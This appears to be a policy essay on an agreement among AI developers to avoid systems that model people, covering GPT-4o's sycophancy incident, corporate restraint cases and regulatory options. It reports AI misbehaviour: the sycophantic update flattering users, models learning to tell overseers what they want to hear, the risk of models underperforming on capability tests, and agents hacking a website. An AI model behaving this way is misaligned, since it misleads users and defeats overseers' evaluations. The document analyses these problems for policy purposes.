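User ratings can make a model worse. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that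 together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the flattery.

The usual tests did not catch the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

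Ratings still have some value. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it considers the ratings only one of several likely causes. But ratings measure whether people approve of an answer, so a developer who optimises for them gets a model that is good at winning approval. This is a problem for a technical system for two reasons. A pleasing answer can be wrong, and the system learns what its overseers want to hear, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's first concern about human models.

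### Where technical gains have come from

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 provides some early evidence on whether human feedback raises technical ability. The model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before training on human feedback and 74.0% after. This feedback came largely from paid raters, and training methods have changed a lot since, so the result is weak evidence of what a billion users could contribute today.

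Training on automatically checkable tasks has produced much larger gains. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, without human ratings. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. This improvement needed no users. R1-Zero was still far from human-blind, because DeepSeek started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

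OpenAI's models fit the same pattern. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. By contrast, OpenAI says its five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT focused on personality and helpfulness.

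However, Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models to be helpful assistants as well as to solve science problems and write code. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of o3's improvement came from checkable tasks and how much came from people.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (training data generated by models or other programs), 机器之心 reports. So a defector could use its revenue to buy computing power that improves its technical models,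 even if no single training run became larger.

We can roughly estimate how much assistant revenue could speed up A's progress using a model from *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), in which the rate of software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45. If A uses the revenue to double its research computing and nothing else changes, its progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37. With four times the computing, the factor is 1.87. The model leaves out user data, so it can't be used to test the flywheel, and its exponents are uncertain.

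Cursor is a good example of how a company can do without a large stock of conversations. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, it built Composer 2.5 from Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Cursor trained it further on code, then used reinforcement learning in a simulated version of its product. Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. However, Cursor has not disclosed all of its training data, which may include data from its users.

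### How far the lead extends, and how to measure it

On this evidence, conversations probably give a defector a substantial lead in serving people and a small one in science and mathematics. Coding falls in between, because success depends partly on whether the program runs and partly on whether it does what the user wanted. A's extra money probably threatens B's technical position more than A's extra data does.

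Members could also improve their own technical systems with a narrower kind of data from use. If a chemist uses a system to plan a synthesis and the laboratory's instruments measure the yield, training on that result teaches the system about chemistry. Training on the chemist's rating of the plan would also teach it something about the chemist, so an agreement could permit training on measured outcomes and forbid training on ratings and comments.

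Members could also reduce a defector's lead in assistants. Hagiu and Wright found that forcing firms to share data can hurt consumers, because a firm that expects to share has less reason to attract users with low prices. That weaker incentive would help a restriction agreement, but sharing would also spread human data among the members. It would make more sense to require a defector to delete the data and any models trained on it.

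A controlled training experiment could show whether user data helps in technical work. A developer would take three copies of the same pretrained model and train them with equal computing power:

- The first copy trains only on technical tasks that a program can check.
- The second trains on the same tasks, but conversations and ratings from an assistant replace some of them.
- The third trains on the same tasks, but technical problems that users brought to the assistant replace some of them, with the users' reactions removed and a program checking the answers.

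The developer would then test all three on new technical problems and, separately, ask users which they prefer. If the second copy beats the first on the technical problems, serving people helps with technical work. If the third does as well as the second, the benefit comes from the problems, which members could collect without learning much about people. Repeating the experiment with ten times as much user data would show whether returns diminish. The most useful figure for the payoff model is how many months a developer without the data would need to catch up.

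The results might differ for a human-blind model, since all three copies would start out knowing a lot about people. The experiment would still be better than guessing, and developers may already have much of what it requires. OpenAI says it often tests many small training changes independently before combining them.

Outsiders would need access to such results. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates computing power. The data on computing power would help to estimate the revenue loop, but none of these measurements isolates the contribution of user data.

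Confidentiality could also make this harder to judge. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A restriction agreement should therefore give evaluators the right to publish the estimated lead in months, even if the training details behind it stay secret.

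## See what happens to a company that holds back alone

Whether A should comply also depends on what it gets if B sells an assistant anyway. In the stag-hunt example, this payoff was 12, compared with 22 if both comply. The lower the payoff is, the more confident A has to be that B will comply. No company is known to have given up general-purpose assistants to avoid human models, so the best evidence comes from companies that gave up other products, customers or research on their own. Such a company can lose customers, investors and staff.

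### Customers, investors and staff

Customers leave most readily when a rival sells something similar and switching is easy, but some also reward a company for refusing business. In early 2026 Anthropic lost its work for the Pentagon because it insisted on limits to military use. A few weeks later it was receiving more than 73% of spending by companies buying AI tools for the first time, according to Axios' *The AI spending flip* (2026). The dispute can't explain all of this, because Anthropic's share had already risen from 40% to 50% before it became public. Still, refusing the Pentagon evidently didn't scare these customers away. A company that stopped selling assistants would be worse off, because it couldn't sell one even to customers who admired its decision.

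Investors who dislike a company's restraint can sue, but they would probably lose. Directors of an American company have a fiduciary duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. Courts rarely overrule a business decision that directors can connect to long-term value, so a board could argue that it avoided assistants because a disaster would ruin the company. It would have a weaker defense if it said it was giving up shareholders' money for the good of humanity. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a measure that Craigslist's controlling owners had used to protect its community culture, because they had not shown that it served shareholders financially.

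A public benefit corporation has more freedom. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). OpenAI became one in October 2025. This status allows a board to hold back but doesn't oblige it to. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in which Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School warn that people appointed to guard a company's mission can harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended. For instance, such guardians might make a company hold back, and its staff and money could then move to a less careful rival.

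Investors can also sell their shares. A lower share price hurts a company even if its board is safe from lawsuits, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares and sell new ones to pay for computing power. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe. Analysts at PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 before its prospectus appeared, and thought the final score could be from 5.5 to 8.5.

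Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever, and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, so the listing is little evidence of how investors would treat a company that slowed down while others didn't.

OpenAI chose not to go public in 2026. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Fortune that it would be "an ill-advised moment" given everything happening with safety, and that the company had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). This suggests that Altman expects public shareholders to make restraint harder. However, Ma also mentions volatile markets and the fall in SpaceX's shares after it went public, either of which would be reason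 enough to wait.

Companies that work only on science have also found investors, but for much smaller sums. Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-design company, raised $600 million in March 2025, on the same day that OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion. Periodic Labs, which combines AI with automated laboratories to find new materials, raised $300 million that September. Lila Sciences, which does similar work across several sciences, had raised $550 million by October. The three companies raised $1.45 billion in total, less than 4% of OpenAI's single round, partly because they were younger and needed less computing power. None of them is known to have promised to avoid human models, so investors in human-blind technical AI might be more cautious.

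Staff may be harder to keep than investors. In 2025 Meta tried to catch up in AI by hiring its rivals' researchers. Sam Altman said it had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, and the New York Times reported a package of about $250 million over four years for one 24-year-old. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) still described Anthropic's competitors as paying top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries. A developer with only technical revenue could not match many such offers.

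But researchers care about more than pay. The venture firm SignalFire found in 2025, before Meta's hiring campaign, that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees through their second year and Meta kept 64%. Periodic Labs attracted more than 20 researchers from Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, so some people prefer working on science to building assistants. Researchers also leave because they think their employer holds back too little. Ma reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, of acting irresponsibly.

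### Seven cases

The table lists seven cases in which companies gave something up without an agreement. Rivals took up the business in five of them. The company later dropped its restriction completely in three cases, relaxed it in one, and mostly kept it in the other three.

| What the company gave up | Who took it up | How soon | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: releasing its chatbot (until 2023) | OpenAI | November 2022 | Google announced its own about ten weeks later |
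| Anthropic: releasing the first Claude (2022) | OpenAI | Within months | Anthropic released it in March 2023 |
| IBM, Amazon, Microsoft: face recognition for police (2020) | Clearview AI and others | Already selling | Mostly lasted |
| Google: AI for weapons (2018) | Palantir, for one major project | By the end of 2019 | Google dropped the pledge in February 2025 |
| Anthropic: firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party (2025) | Not known | Not known | No known reversal |
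| Anthropic: two military uses (2026) | OpenAI, then others | Hours | Anthropic has not given in |
| Anthropic: general sale of Mythos (2026) | Apparently nobody by the end of June | – | Anthropic sold a safeguarded version after two months |

This list includes only cases that became public, often because of a dispute. Companies rarely announce a decision not to build something, so the proportions would probably differ in a complete list.

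### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Google's case is the closest of these to a restriction agreement, because the company held back a chatbot very like a general-purpose assistant. Google engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer built the chatbot, called Meena and later LaMDA, and repeatedly tried to release it to the public. Business Insider reports that executives refused because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness, so the two men left near the end of 2021 to start their own company. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had personally asked them to stay.

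Google had mixed motives for holding back. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports Pichai's explanation that the systems were not yet safe and reliable enough. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Fox Business, adds that executives feared for the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of its revenue. A company that holds back partly to protect an existing business will stop when holding back threatens that business more than going ahead would.

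Google was still holding back its own chatbot when OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In December, CEO Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI division, were still defending that caution to employees, according to Gizmodo. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023 and opened it to users in March. A former employee alleges that a manager edited the findings of reviewers who had called the product unsafe (Fox Business' *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*). If so, holding back alone led to a more careless release than Google might otherwise have made. Alphabet also lost about $100 billion in market value in one day, after an advertisement showed Bard making a factual error.

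Google recovered, and its Gemini models are now among the strongest available. But in 2024 it paid a reported $2.7 billion for a deal that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. So waiting was expensive but survivable for a very rich company that had kept developing its chatbot in private.

Anthropic was not rich and had about 50 employees when it finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. The model was far more powerful than any chatbot its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had seen, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, but he held it back because he feared starting an arms race. He has since said that Anthropic could release its model once somebody else had started the race, and that "probably the world gained a few months" (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*). Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic lost its market lead because of the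 decision, NDTV reports.

Even those few months are uncertain. Some critics suspect that people at OpenAI had heard about Claude and hurried to release ChatGPT. If so, keeping Claude private may have gained very little time. What Anthropic lost by waiting is also hard to estimate, since nobody knows how well a company of 50 people would have coped with success like ChatGPT's.

Both companies reversed quickly because they had a working chatbot ready. A member that truly complied with a restriction agreement would not have one, so it would take longer to respond than Google did.

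### Police and military customers

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies withdrew from police face recognition within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose face recognition altogether. Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police departments until Congress passed a law. Clearview AI, which matches faces against photographs it collects from the web, said it would keep working with police. In 2023 its chief executive told the BBC that American police had run nearly a million searches with its software.

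Clearview was selling to the police before the others withdrew, so their withdrawal didn't create its business, but it also didn't stop the activity they objected to. Their restraint has mostly lasted. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and in 2024 Microsoft barred American police from using its OpenAI service for face recognition. IBM's record is less clear. In 2023 it signed a contract to build a biometric system with face matching for the British government, though it said this did not break its promise. The companies gave up little by holding back. Microsoft said in 2020 that it had no police customers for face recognition.

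In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google let its contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over the work by the end of 2019, and by 2025 its Maven contract had a ceiling of about $1.3 billion. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025, when Hassabis and a colleague pointed to global competition for leadership in AI. The pledge had lasted nearly seven years, far longer than Google's caution with chatbots.

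Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how fast rivals with products ready can replace a company that holds back. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained on February 26 that Anthropic had refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The next day the defence secretary ended the company's contract and declared it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, AP reports. Altman had been negotiating with the Pentagon while hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees were signing a letter in support of Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

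It is less clear whether OpenAI agreed to what Anthropic had refused. Altman said his contract included the same restrictions, and AP could not establish why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. If Altman is right, Anthropic lost the customer but kept a rival from offering the two uses. By May, eight companies had agreed to supply the classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The department also wrote that it wanted to avoid depending on any one vendor, and achieving that would leave the next company that refuses with less bargaining power.

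Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reports that the contract was worth up to $200 million, compared with Anthropic's annual revenue of $14 billion. The supply-chain label was the bigger threat, because it stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing, The Next Web reported. The company has still not accepted the two uses. Amodei said in his February statement that Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That restriction is easier to keep because it fits American government policy.

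### Promises to pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No leading laboratory paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. But the letter had asked for a verifiable pause by all key actors and offered no way to arrange one. Its failure is evidence against relying on appeals to individual companies, but weaker evidence about whether a signed agreement would work.

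Anthropic made a more specific promise in September 2023, when its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if a model reached a given level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that it could not meet some of the higher standards alone, that tests had not clearly shown when a model crossed a threshold, and that government action had been slow. It kept the existing safeguards, which it had managed to put in place alone at reasonable cost.

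In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the main reason as a collective action problem, because a company that paused while others continued would fall behind and, by its own account, lose its ability to do safety research. They note that the old policy already had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They had therefore doubted it would ever pause, and on balance preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Anthropic (2026) later clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate.

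Williams and Freund mention another flaw in Anthropic's old policy. Reaching a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one. A member of a restriction agreement would have the same reason not to find human models in its own systems, so outsiders should do the testing.

Short pauses are more feasible. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks in 2026 after AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The pause does not seem to have driven customers away. By late August, OpenAI's annualised revenue had risen 35% since the start of the quarter (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). But OpenAI kept selling its products throughout, so it gave up much less than it would have by leaving a market.

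### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic also provided a rough test of what happens when a company takes its best product off the market, though it was forced to do so. On June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded version of Mythos, which it had earlier called too dangerous to release broadly. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using either model because of a reported way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

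*Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) tracked what developers did in the meantime, using traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to models from many companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% in the last full week of June, and its traffic shrank by about 5% while the market grew. The Chinese company Z.ai announced a new model, GLM-5.2, on June 16. Its share rose from zero to 6.7% in two weeks.

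Fable's absence explains at most part of this. Anthropic's share had been 19.1% the week before Fable's release, so it lost only 1.5 percentage points from its level before Fable. GLM-5.2 cost about a tenth as much as Fable and would probably have attracted developers anyway. It also gained more than Anthropic lost, so some of its traffic came from other companies. Developers who use OpenRouter can also switch models unusually easily.

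Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June and then rebounded, Hammond reports, and Fable's high price has since limited its sales more than political worries have. OpenAI could not take full advantage because the government had also asked it to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had also kept selling its other Claude models. A company that gave up assistants permanently would have no substitute to sell and could not promise its customers a return date.

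### When restraint lasts

The size of the forgone business explains much of the difference between these cases. Microsoft had no police customers, and Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth little more than 1% of a year's revenue. Chatbots, by contrast, threatened Google's main business and became Anthropic's main business. Google's weapons pledge is a partial exception, because the company could easily afford to keep it but dropped it anyway. This suggests that a change in politics or management can be enough to end such a pledge.

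General-purpose assistants clearly belong in the same category as the chatbots. Even counting only consumers, they bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, so a company that gave them up alone would be making the kind of sacrifice that Google and Anthropic each stopped making within four months of ChatGPT's release.

Anthropic did better with partial restraint. It kept Mythos from general sale for two months and then sold it with safeguards. At the end of June, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so apparently no rival had caught up. A company with a large lead can wait for a while without losing it, but a restriction agreement would have to last much longer than two months.

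### Whether one company can pull the others along

Amodei believes that a responsible company can change its rivals' behaviour by competing with them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and a candidate chooses Anthropic because of it. Amodei then asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that the leading company has the most influence.

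Williams and Freund provide some independent support for this. They count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and credit these frameworks with shaping laws in California, New York and the European Union. It is harder to check Amodei's account of recruitment, or his statement that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and he has an obvious interest in both.

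Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which makes its rivals race too. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate. He also worries that candidates may praise a practice merely to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of how much recruits care. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, and noted in September that the concern had not led him to postpone Anthropic's planned listing. Karpf also thinks monitoring fails unless a government can force companies to accept it.

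Rivals seem to copy practices that let them keep selling their products. They published safety frameworks, and some added filters against biological weapons. No rival is known to have given up a major product because Anthropic did, and Anthropic itself dropped the promise that could have hurt it the most. A company that left the assistant market would also lose much of the commercial lead its influence depends on.

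Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The same separation would be useful in a restriction agreement. For example, A could promise to let outsiders test its technical models for knowledge of people whatever its rivals do, and promise to give up assistants only if B and the other main developers do too.

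## Choose what the rule restricts

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law held the company to it. A binding legal mandate would take that choice away from members and could also bind companies that never signed. Amodei hopes good practices spread from one company to the next, but he doesn't rely on it. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes his warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

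A mandate has to restrict something an inspector or a court can recognise. Knowledge of people is a poor candidate because it has no fixed location among a model's billions of parameters, so lawmakers would have to restrict something connected with it instead.

### Six places to draw the line

| Restrict | What the rule bans | Who checks | Cost to honest science | Easiest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
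| Training data | Text about how people think, feel and decide, and ratings by people | Auditors who can see the data and training records | High, since most papers and clinical notes need filtering | Synthetic data from a model that knows people |
| Measured capability | Scores above a ceiling on tests of predicting or persuading people | Independent testers | Moderate, mostly in medicine and social science | Training the model to fail the tests |
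| Product and interface | Open-ended conversation | Anyone who can buy the product | Low to moderate, since scientists can't ask in plain language | Another company adds the chat window |
| Customers and uses | Sale to the public, or for purposes such as marketing | Auditors of sales and usage records | Low for large laboratories, high for students and small firms | Resale by a permitted customer |
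| Scale of training | Training runs above a set number of operations | Inspectors at data centres | High for large scientific models, none for small ones | More efficient methods, or fine-tuning |
| Liability | Nothing, but sellers pay for harm | Courts, after the harm | Low, unless insurers refuse to cover AI | A subsidiary with few assets |

A rule on training data would target the danger most directly. A developer would keep equations, code, molecular structures and instrument readings, and discard novels, news and conversations. Scientific papers are harder to classify, because scientists write them partly to persuade reviewers. The rule would also have to cover feedback because, as Shah pointed out, people who judge a system's reasoning teach it about themselves.

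Auditors would need to see the data. A bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their data, weights, architecture and interface before deployment, according to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*.

A ceiling on measured capability would let developers use any data they liked as long as the model stayed bad at understanding people. The rule would need a numerical limit. For example, it might bar models from predicting people's choices in psychology experiments better than a simple statistical baseline does. It would also need a separate test of persuasion, because o3 persuaded people even though it was poor at finding out what a target knew. Developers would want low scores on these tests instead of the usual high ones, and a capable model can learn to underperform.

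Drafters could borrow from the product definition in California's 2025 law on companion chatbots. The law regulates, but doesn't ban, systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. A restriction agreement would need a broader definition that also covers office assistants that aren't companions. A stricter agreement would permit only structured requests, such as a molecule and a dose, and structured answers.

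The great advantage of a product rule is that breaches are public, so the detection lag is close to zero. But the model behind a permitted product may still contain a great deal of knowledge about people. A could train a complete assistant, sell only its chemistry functions, and launch the rest on the day the agreement fails.

A rule that restricts who can be a customer has the same weakness and is harder to check. Anthropic couldn't tell which of Fable's users were foreigners, and it is no easier to tell a chemist from someone who falsely claims to be one. Real chemists can also ask for help with things other than chemistry, such as relationship advice.

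Strict liability directly lowers the payoff from selling an assistant, because the seller pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Suppose expected damages cost every seller 5 per quarter in the worked example. Then d falls from 40 to 35 and n from 18 to 13, while c stays at 22. The ratio (d − c)/(d − n) falls from 0.82 to 0.59, so the agreement can hold with a detection lag of 17 quarters instead of six.

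Those damages may be hard to collect. Someone manipulated by an assistant may never notice, and would struggle to prove it in court. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns, which legal scholars call the judgment-proof problem. A milder rule would require reasonable care. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office opens with a duty of care for chatbot developers, which at least singles out products that talk to people.

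A designer would probably want both a training-data rule, which reduces the danger but is slow to check, and a product rule, which removes most of the extra revenue and can be checked quickly. Scale is better used to decide which companies have to report than what they may build.

### A drug-discovery model under each rule

Suppose a company wants one system to predict a new drug's side effects, recruit patients for the trial and explain the results to doctors. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists steps in drug testing that AI may soon take over, including predicting toxicity without tests on several animal species, choosing doses, and simulating a control group so that a trial needs fewer participants. Most of these steps require knowledge of the body and very little knowledge of how people think.

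Some side effects are psychological, though. European regulators suspended the weight-loss drug rimonabant in 2008 because it roughly doubled the risk of psychiatric disorders. A ban on all data about people would leave a model unable to predict this, or any other side effect in humans. A better data rule would allow coded outcomes. Drug regulators already use a standard dictionary, MedDRA, with codes for depression and suicidal thoughts, so a model could learn that a type of molecule makes these more common without reading what any patient said. However, codes lose detail, and a strange new side effect may first appear in somebody's own description.

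A capability ceiling could likewise permit predictions about groups and forbid predictions about individuals. Simulated control groups are a borderline case because the simulation has to reproduce a psychological effect. Patients who take a placebo often improve, partly because they expect to. The company could supply the simulation with the average improvement from earlier trials.

Recruiting for a trial means finding eligible patients and persuading them to take part. A model trained on coded records can find eligible patients, for instance by comparing their kidney function with the trial's entry criteria. Under a data rule or a capability ceiling, employees would have to do the persuading, and the company would lose predictions of who is likely to drop out. A product rule would also leave persuasion to employees if it covered messages to patients as well as chat windows.

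A rule about who can be a customer wouldn't stop the drug company from using a system with a detailed human model to talk sick people into joining a trial, because the company would obviously be a permitted customer. A limit on scale wouldn't prevent this either, since a fairly small language model can write persuasive letters. Liability might, because the company would have to pay patients it had misled.

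Explaining results to doctors also takes some understanding of what they know and might misread. Under a product rule, the system could produce tables and dose curves but couldn't answer a doctor's questions in conversation. A data rule or a ceiling would leave the explanation to a medical writer, perhaps with worse results. A customer rule would allow the whole conversation if doctors are permitted customers, and a scale rule would allow it if the model is small enough. Strict liability would make the company responsible for bad explanations, so the company would probably have a person check them.

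The company could therefore keep most of the scientific benefit by dividing the work. A technical model would predict side effects, ordinary software would match patients to trials, and employees would handle communication. The company would pay more in wages and take somewhat longer, but Amodei estimates that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators, so a few more weeks of medical writing would matter little.

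### What existing texts restrict

The best-known laws and proposals restrict generality, scale or particular hazards. None limits what a model may know about people in general, so none could be used as written in a restriction agreement. Some would forbid human-blind technical AI while permitting an assistant.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's guidelines from 2025 generally include any model that took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with as many operations doesn't qualify. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. It bans neither kind of model, and mostly requires developers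 to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and, for the largest models, assess and reduce the risks.

The Act's narrower provisions are more useful to a drafter. They ban certain harmful manipulation. They also ban inferring people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a model that infers somebody's mood from their messages falls outside the definition. Without the biometric condition, "emotions or intentions" would be a good start for a definition of human modelling.

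The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is far stricter, but it targets superintelligence. The Act defines this partly by breadth, as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across many domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

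The bill also bans any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to superintelligence, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

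Only deception has much to do with knowledge of people, and a model could know people very well without deceiving anybody. A good human-blind system for mathematics and programming could probably speed up AI research, and one for chemistry could help design weapons. A developer could comply fully with a restriction agreement and still commit a crime under this bill.

Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to build "tool AI" and forgo systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* sets out his plan, which would initially cap the computing behind any model output at 10^27 operations in total and 10^20 per second. Developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems would face strict liability, and each company involved could have to pay for all the harm. Developers could avoid this liability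 by showing that a system is small, weak, narrow, passive or otherwise safe enough.

Aguirre's example of a system that deserves lower liability is a trustworthy but limited personal assistant. This makes sense if the danger comes from powerful systems acting independently. But if it comes from human models, the assistant should face more liability than an autonomous system for running chemistry experiments, because only the assistant needs a human model. The safe harbour for narrow systems might cover the chemistry system, but not one that works across all of science and engineering.

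MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mainly restricts the scale of training. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and does not restrict smaller runs. It also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each performing roughly 10^15 operations per second at 40% efficiency, would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations.

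These limits are relatively easy to check, but they would do a poor job of separating the general-purpose models that a restriction agreement targets from specialized ones. ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10^24 operations and would be just over the limit. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23, so a developer could train a similar model with approval. The draft is also designed to let people keep using current AI applications, so today's assistants would stay on sale.

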